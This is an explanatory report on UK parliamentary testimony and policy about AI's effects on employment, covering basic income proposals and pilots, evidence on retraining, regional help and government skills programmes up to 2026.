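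Moore came closer to a mechanism when she asked who would own the robots and suggested that a local or national body, such as a sovereign wealth fund, could pay a dividend to people who would not otherwise benefit from them. Such a fund holds shares, so its income rises with profits and nobody has to decide which machines have replaced which workers. But a government has to buy or take the shares first, and if it builds up the fund slowly, the dividend will be very small for years.

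Moore also wanted the government to treat spending on social care as an investment. The institute she directed at University College London had recently proposed universal basic services, under which the state provides essentials such as housing, food and transport free to those who need them. She did not raise the idea in this session. These services protect people from rising prices but give them less choice than cash does.

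Taiwan's government plans to pay every resident an "AI dividend" of NT$10,000 (roughly $300) in 2027, according to the basic income campaigner Santens (2026) in *ITSA Newsletter*. The payment resembles Moore's dividend, but it comes out of the government budget and is too small to live on.

### Buston and his critics on universal basic income

A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to everyone, with no means test or work requirement. Buston told the Lords that it "definitely has potential as an idea", and he wanted the government to pilot it. But he cautioned that people get much of their sense of purpose from their jobs, which a payment does not replace. He thought a new social contract would have to provide that purpose, but he did not describe one.

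John Hawksworth of PwC raised practical problems with UBI, namely its cost and the risk that people would have less reason to work and create wealth, but he still thought governments might consider it. Chace rejected it because it would pay too little. He told the APPG AI that a country's society would collapse if it could provide only a subsistence income for half its population. His alternative, more a hope than a policy, was "radical abundance", a future in which machines make most things very cheap.

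Chace's and Hawksworth's objections are hard to meet at the same time. Paying £100 a week to each of Britain's roughly 52 million adults would cost about £270 billion a year, before any savings on existing benefits, while income tax raised about £180 billion in 2017–18. Yet £100 is less than a quarter of average weekly pay in West Bromwich West, one of the poorer seats in Future Advocacy's 2020 study. A bigger payment would partly meet Chace's objection but strengthen both of Hawksworth's.

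The balance between these objections also depends on how much work is left. Discouraging people from working matters while employers still need them. If Buston's long-term view is right and there is less work to do, it matters less, but taxes on wages could no longer fund the payment. The money would have to come from profits or from public ownership of the machines, a problem Susskind said nobody was close to solving.

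### What became of the trials

Buston told the Lords it was great that UBI trials were going on around the world, "including in Scotland, in Fife". No trial was running in Fife. In September 2017 the Scottish Government had said it would help councils explore the idea, according to basicincome.scot (2020). In May 2018 it confirmed £250,000 for a feasibility study by Fife, Edinburgh, Glasgow and North Ayrshire, according to Carnegie UK's *Exploring the practicalities of a Basic Income pilot* (2024). *Scottish cities find basic income pilot would be 'desirable but challenging'* (Wray, 2020) reported that the councils and their partners concluded in June 2020 that a pilot was desirable but faced legislative, technical and delivery obstacles. Some of the obstacles lay with the UK government, which controls most taxes and benefits, and the pilot did not go ahead.

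Other places have run many guaranteed income pilots. Economic Security Project's *Right on Time* (2026) counts more than 250 in the United States in the past decade. These pilots pay regular cash that people can spend as they like, but usually to a chosen group and for a limited time.

In Atlanta, 300 low-income residents received $500 a month. *Can political leadership help move guaranteed income from temporary pilots* (Mureithi, 2026) reports that employment did not change and housing became more stable. Recipients were more than twice as likely as a comparison group to be able to afford an unexpected $400 bill. Santens reports that a pilot in Somerville, Massachusetts, raised incomes by more than the payments themselves, which suggests that recipients did not give up much other income.

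The largest body of evidence comes from poorer countries. Knight (2026), in *U.S. National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) publishes meta-analisis*, quotes a review of 115 studies of 72 cash programmes, which found that unconditional payments increased how much people worked and improved their psychological wellbeing. Cash can help a poor farmer or trader do more work by buying seed, tools or stock. This is less likely to apply to a British call-centre worker whose employer has bought new software.

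A smaller pilot in the Peruvian Amazon shows why the amount of paid work can be a misleading measure. The UBI piloters network (2026) reports that people in three Indigenous communities relied less on insecure wage work elsewhere, spent more time on their own farms, families and community projects, and had better wellbeing. This looks a little like Buston's optimistic future, but the recipients had land to work and also received training, and the survey covered only 82 of them.

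These results weaken the claim that cash makes people stop working, at least when the payments are modest and temporary. Most of the accounts come from organisations that favour such payments, so they may emphasise the successes. None of the trials shows how people fare when a whole town has lost its work, which was Buston's worry when he spoke of purpose. Small trials also don't show what would happen if a government raised taxes to pay everyone.

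The most relevant British trial took place in Wales, where 18-year-olds leaving care received £1,600 a month before tax for two years. Payments began in August 2022. The Welsh Government's *Basic income for care leavers in Wales pilot evaluation* (2026) is the first report since the payments ended and draws on interviews and focus groups with the young people and the professionals who support them. The evaluators are also measuring the effects on health, wellbeing, finances, education and employment. The Welsh Government expects another annual report in early 2027 and the final evaluation after that.

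## Education, retraining and help for the places hit hardest

Buston accused ministers and the other parties of planning for AI's benefits and neglecting its downsides. He told the Lords that MPs had mentioned AI a record 19 times in the Commons the year before, and that he saw too little grappling with the subject in the civil service, the government or the opposition.

This criticism was slightly unfair. The Conservatives had promised a national retraining scheme in their 2017 manifesto, and eight days after Buston gave evidence the Chancellor set aside £64 million for its first courses, in digital and construction skills. But that is about £8 for each of the 8 million jobs that Future Advocacy later estimated to be at high risk, so he had a point about the scale of the effort.

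### The six requests of October 2017

Buston had listed what he wanted from the government a month earlier, in his written statement to the APPG AI:

- Commission detailed research into which employees automation was most likely to displace. He thought national forecasts were too coarse to show who would need help.
- Use the results to draw up targeted strategies for different sectors, regions and groups of people. Tech Monitor's *Will robots wipe out your town?* reported that Future Advocacy also warned against "one-size-fits-all" policies and against repeating the mistakes made when mining and manufacturing declined.
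- Draft a White Paper, a formal statement of planned policy, on adapting education to AI.
- Research other models of income and taxation that would share the new wealth more fairly.
- Make AI a central pillar of the industrial strategy and of trade deals after Brexit, because he expected large economic gains.
- Keep migration rules open enough for companies and universities to recruit the best AI and robotics specialists from anywhere in the world.

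Most of this is a request to find things out or write things down. Buston named no sum of money, no deadline and no body to do the work. That is understandable, since nobody knew which workers would lose their jobs, but it meant a minister could agree with nearly all of it without spending anything. The government's industrial strategy, published six weeks later, made AI one of its four "grand challenges", but there is no reason to credit Buston with that, because ministers had commissioned their AI review months before.

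His requests also conflict with each other. He told the Lords that the government should invest heavily in AI, "pouring fuel on the fire" of Britain's computer scientists and technology companies, but faster progress would probably make the job losses come sooner. The usual answer is that foreign companies will sell the same systems to British employers anyway, so Britain may as well have the profits and the tax. That argument holds only if the government spends some of the tax on the people who lose out. If it followed his advice on investment and ignored the rest, call-centre workers could end up worse off than if it had followed none of his advice.

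### What schools should teach

When Lord Swinfen asked whether the education system would prepare young people for a world dominated by AI, Buston said "definitely no". In the short term, he wanted many more people to learn science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), and schools to encourage girls in particular, because men dominate the technology industry. Another reason to encourage girls, which he did not mention, is that women held over 70% of the jobs considered vulnerable to automation, according to official statistics cited by LabourList. If few women work in the growing technology industry, they will lose more jobs to automation than men and get fewer of the new ones.

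In the long run he expected machines to take over technical work too. He thought jobs that need creativity, empathy, interpersonal skills or a high level of dexterity would "remain human for longest". He also wanted schools to teach resilience and help people direct their own learning, because he expected workers to change jobs often and retrain each time. Henrietta Moore similarly argued for blurring the line between student and worker, so that people return to training several times in a career.

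Buston wanted creativity to be taught from a very early age. He told the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence that it is very hard to teach a 44-year-old to be creative and "pretty hard" to teach a secondary school pupil. A White Paper would have made ministers set out one plan for nurseries, schools and adult training.

Early schooling could do little for the workers on Future Advocacy's map, because a child who was four in 2017 turns 18 in 2031, by which time PwC expected much of the automation to have happened. And if a 44-year-old can't learn to be creative, it makes little sense to give employees ongoing training in creativity, critical thinking, communication and care, as Pick and colleagues recommended in 2020. Buston gave the Lords no evidence for his remark, and he may have overstated it.

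He also said little about who would do the teaching. Peter McOwan told the parliamentary group that over 75% of computer science teachers were not specialists and that Britain needed to train another 8,000 within five years.

David Edgerton doubted that there was a shortage of scientists. He told the Lords that so many science and engineering graduates went to work in the City of London that Britain had arguably trained too many. But the parliamentary group's report cites a survey in which 46% of businesses blamed their trouble in recruiting on a shortage of STEM graduates. Edgerton and the businesses could both be right if banks pay better than engineering firms, but in that case more graduates would not solve the businesses' problem.

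### Building the machines

Richard Susskind thought that teaching people the skills machines lack was the wrong aim. In his view people can either compete with the new systems or build them, and the share of work in which humans do better is shrinking. He wanted universities to train people to develop the systems that will replace today's ways of working, and told the committee that others would do it otherwise.

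This is good advice for a strong mathematics student and for a country that wants an AI industry. It is much less useful to a displaced warehouse worker, since few people can do this work and employers need few of them. Shamus Rae of KPMG estimated that one new engineering job appeared for every four jobs displaced in high-skill areas, with a worse ratio in low-skill ones. At that rate, 250 new jobs would appear for every 1,000 professional jobs a region lost, probably for different people and perhaps in another region.

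Software work has also turned out to be less secure than either man suggested, since jobs in London's technology industry are unusually exposed to generative AI. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden gave the parliamentary group a more modest aim, which has held up better. She said that not everyone needs to be a good coder, just as not every driver needs to be a mechanic, but everyone needs some sense of what AI can and can't do.

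### Does retraining work?

Much of the best evidence comes from the United States. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan followed workers in Washington State who had lost long-held jobs in the early 1990s. In *Estimating the returns to community college schooling for displaced workers* (2005), they found that a year of community college raised long-term earnings by about 9% for men and 13% for women. Technical, mathematics and science courses raised them more, by about 14% and 29%, while less technical courses raised them little or not at all. This supports Buston's short-term emphasis on STEM, though the study did not separately examine training in creativity or empathy.

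A 9% gain makes up for only part of the pay workers lose when they lose a good job. In an earlier study of Pennsylvania, the same economists found that long-serving workers who lost their jobs at struggling firms still earned about 25% less several years later. A loss of that size would cut a £30,000 salary to £22,500, and a year of college would then add about £2,000, roughly a quarter of what was lost. The two studies cover different states, so the comparison is only rough.

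People who choose to go to college may also be more determined than those who don't, which would make the results look too good. A randomised trial for the US Department of Labor (Fortson and colleagues, 2017) avoided this problem and found that access to government-funded training did not raise earnings or employment in the 30 months after people joined the trial. However, many people in the comparison group found training elsewhere, so the trial measures the effect of the funding better than the effect of the courses.

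Thirty months may also be too soon to judge. David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber reviewed more than 200 evaluations of employment programmes in *What Works?* (2018). They found average effects close to zero in the first year and better ones after two or three years, especially for training. So retraining helps some people, but slowly. They need something to live on in the meantime, which is why Buston was sensible to ask for financial support alongside retraining.

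Employers may not wait that long. One witness told a House of Commons committee that it was an open question whether firms would retrain their staff or "simply rehire workers with the right skills". The choice is partly up to managers. In Big Issue's *AI may be coming for your job*, James Hayton of Warwick Business School described a company whose AI system cut the time it took to schedule social care visits from three days to three hours. Hayton said the company could have dismissed 90% of the employees but instead moved them into customer and business development.

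### Creativity and empathy in 2026

As early as 2017, Susskind disputed the idea that empathy was safe from automation. He told the Lords that machines could already tell a fake smile from a real one better than people could. He also described a Japanese hospital, short of nurses, where a robot in every room responded when a patient became agitated. He accepted that such a machine feels nothing, but thought it should often be compared with having no nurse at all rather than with having a wonderful one.

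Later experiments support him. John Ayers and colleagues (2023) asked health professionals to compare doctors' and ChatGPT's answers to patients' questions from an online forum. The professionals preferred ChatGPT's answers 79% of the time and rated 45% of them as empathetic, compared with 5% of the doctors' answers. The doctors were busy volunteers typing short replies, so this was not their best work. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, found that writers who received story ideas from AI wrote stories that readers judged more creative but that were also more alike. Both studies used models far weaker than today's.

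It is therefore hard to agree with Lord Clement-Jones, who chaired the 2017 inquiry and told the Lords in April 2026 that AI cannot replicate creativity and critical reasoning. Those skills may still be worth teaching. POST cites a 2023 World Economic Forum survey in which more than 800 companies put creative thinking and resilience among the five skills they were most likely to look for. Customers may also want a human even where a machine performs as well. Yidan Yin and colleagues (2024) found that people felt more heard when a reply was written by AI than by a person, but that the effect weakened once they learned where the reply came from.

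Buston told the Lords that education should develop dexterity along with the other abilities on his list, but he did not say how. John Hawksworth of PwC recommended vocational training for young people, which is one way to do it. Of the abilities Buston listed, dexterity has probably been the least affected by AI, since generative AI has affected desk work most.

### Help for particular places

When Lord Giddens asked whether it was too early to plan, Buston said "definitely not". He wanted better research into regional effects, followed by regional strategies that combined investment with financial and psychological support for people who might lose their jobs.

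His main example was the call centre. He had predicted in 2016 that good enough software would replace most of the staff, and he now added that call centres operate in a highly competitive market. If one company cuts its costs with good software, its rivals have to do the same or lose business. A town with several call centres could then lose most of those jobs within a few years, even after a decade without change. People who lose the same kind of job at once also compete with each other for the remaining work. A training course started at that point would produce its first graduates too late, which is the best argument for planning before anyone knows when the losses will come.

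Azeem Azhar agreed about the support but thought employers should pay for part of it. He compared job losses to carbon emissions, a cost that companies impose on others and should help pay. He wanted companies to give laid-off workers training and emotional support.

The 2020 briefing by Pick and colleagues made the regional case more concrete. Buston was one of its three authors, so its ideas are not necessarily his.

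They proposed training centres for renewable energy in areas affected by automation, and cited an estimate that the industry could create a net 1.33 million jobs. But the estimate was based on Britain getting all its primary energy, including fuel for heating and transport, from renewables by 2030. The present government's target for that year covers only electricity. The jobs would also be at wind farms, ports and factories, which may not be near a displaced shop worker in Heywood.

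They also wanted to move the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy from London to the North, so that officials would work closer to the places most affected. A move would bring some well-paid jobs to one city, but it would make little difference to a town fifty miles away. The government abolished the department in 2023 and split its work among three others, all headquartered in London.

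On tax, they called in general terms for the new wealth to be shared more fairly, and asked for research into local relief for businesses that create jobs in affected areas. Such relief can attract employers, but some would have hired anyway and others just move from nearby towns, so the research would have been worth doing first.

Their last proposal was better transport and broadband. Pick and colleagues cited figures showing that 60% of people in the North East used the internet, compared with 86% in London. These figures measure use, and people may stay offline because of cost or lack of confidence as well as poor connections. Hayton gives the proposal some support, since he expects people in regions with below-average spending on education and technology to miss out on the new AI jobs "without massive investment". He lists workforce education alongside infrastructure, and better broadband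 alone will not give people the qualifications they need for work.

### A public that wasn't worried

Buston cited Future Advocacy's annual opinion poll on AI, in which 28% of people were worried about jobs in their area. He told the Lords that the public seemed either less worried or less aware than it might be, and he thought the government and employers should do something about this. Moore explained it by saying that nobody had asked workers to help shape the technology they would use.

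The poll's figure of 7% for people worried about their own job probably understates public concern, because it covers all adults, including pensioners and others with no job to lose. YouGov surveyed workers for a commission on technology and asked about the next ten years, according to the Fabian Society's *Workers and technology*. About Manchester reported that 23% of them worried that their job might no longer be needed, although 73% were confident that they could update their skills.

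People have since become much more pessimistic about automation's effect on the country as a whole. Smith's *Britons think artificial intelligence will cost jobs but not their own* reports a YouGov poll taken after BT announced large job cuts in 2023. It found that 64% of people expected automation to destroy more jobs than it created, but only 25% of workers thought machines would mostly do jobs like theirs in 30 years. According to Workplace Insight's *AI will either save work or destroy it apparently*, about 60% of the public now want the government to slow AI down to protect jobs. Buston wanted people to be more concerned, but he had also called for faster investment in AI, and people who are worried may well oppose that.

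### The Lords report and the National Retraining Scheme

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence published *AI in the UK* in April 2018. The committee wrote that many of the hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality", but it still called a significant government investment in skills and training "imperative" and expected retraining to become a lifelong necessity. It also recommended more visas for people with valuable AI skills, better support for computing teachers, and lessons for all children on the ethical design and use of technology.

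Much of this matches what Buston had asked for, but all eight witnesses at the parliamentary group's meeting wanted changes to education, and the summary does not credit him. The summary also contains no proposal for particular regions, the part of his case that set him apart from the other witnesses.

The committee thought that the National Retraining Scheme could become "a vital part of our economy" if the government developed it with industry and learned from the problems with apprenticeships. Computer Weekly's *Government welcomes Lords AI report, vaunts industrial strategy* (2018) reported that the government's reply was supportive. The scheme's first service, a website that opened in the Liverpool area in 2019, helped adults without degrees identify other jobs that might suit their skills and find courses. In October 2020, before the scheme had reached most of the people it was meant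 for, the government folded it into a broader National Skills Fund. Four months later, in the *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), ministers assured the committee that they took seriously its message that there was "no room for complacency".

### Government policy in 2025 and 2026

Recent policy has concentrated on teaching people to use AI. In November 2025 the minister Lord Leong told the Lords that AI was central to Britain's growth strategy and that the government needed to close the skills gap, according to Parallel Parliament (2025). The government's original target was to give 7.5 million workers essential AI skills by 2030, in partnership with companies including Google, IBM, Microsoft and NVIDIA. By February 2026 the target had risen to 10 million, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI* (2026). Westminster Brief's *Employment*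 reports that the programme had reached 1.7 million people by July.

In the April debate, transcribed in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Clement-Jones cited government research showing that 84% of workers had done no AI training in the past year. He called the programme welcome but insufficient, and asked for personal learning accounts so people could choose their own courses. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, replied that the programme was extremely ambitious in its reach.

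It is large, but its purpose differs from the one Buston had in mind. It helps people who already have jobs use AI at work, which may make some of them harder to replace. A call handler whose call centre has closed needs a new occupation and an income while learning it.

The government has moved closer to Buston's first request, which was for research. Westminster Brief's *AI labour market changes* reports that the government's Future of Work Unit is a centre of expertise on how AI is changing jobs and works with businesses and academics. Westminster Brief's *Technology Adoption Review* reports that a minister promised a plan to balance "growing homegrown talent" against attracting people from other countries. That is more guarded than Buston's call for the best people from all over the world.

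Regional help has changed least. When a peer asked in July how the government would make sure no region fell behind, the minister answered that it was equipping people "in all regions of the country" and gave no separate plan for the most exposed regions. Older workers' prospects are also unsettled, and a House of Commons committee has been asking witnesses whether the government's retraining entitlements suit people later in their working lives.
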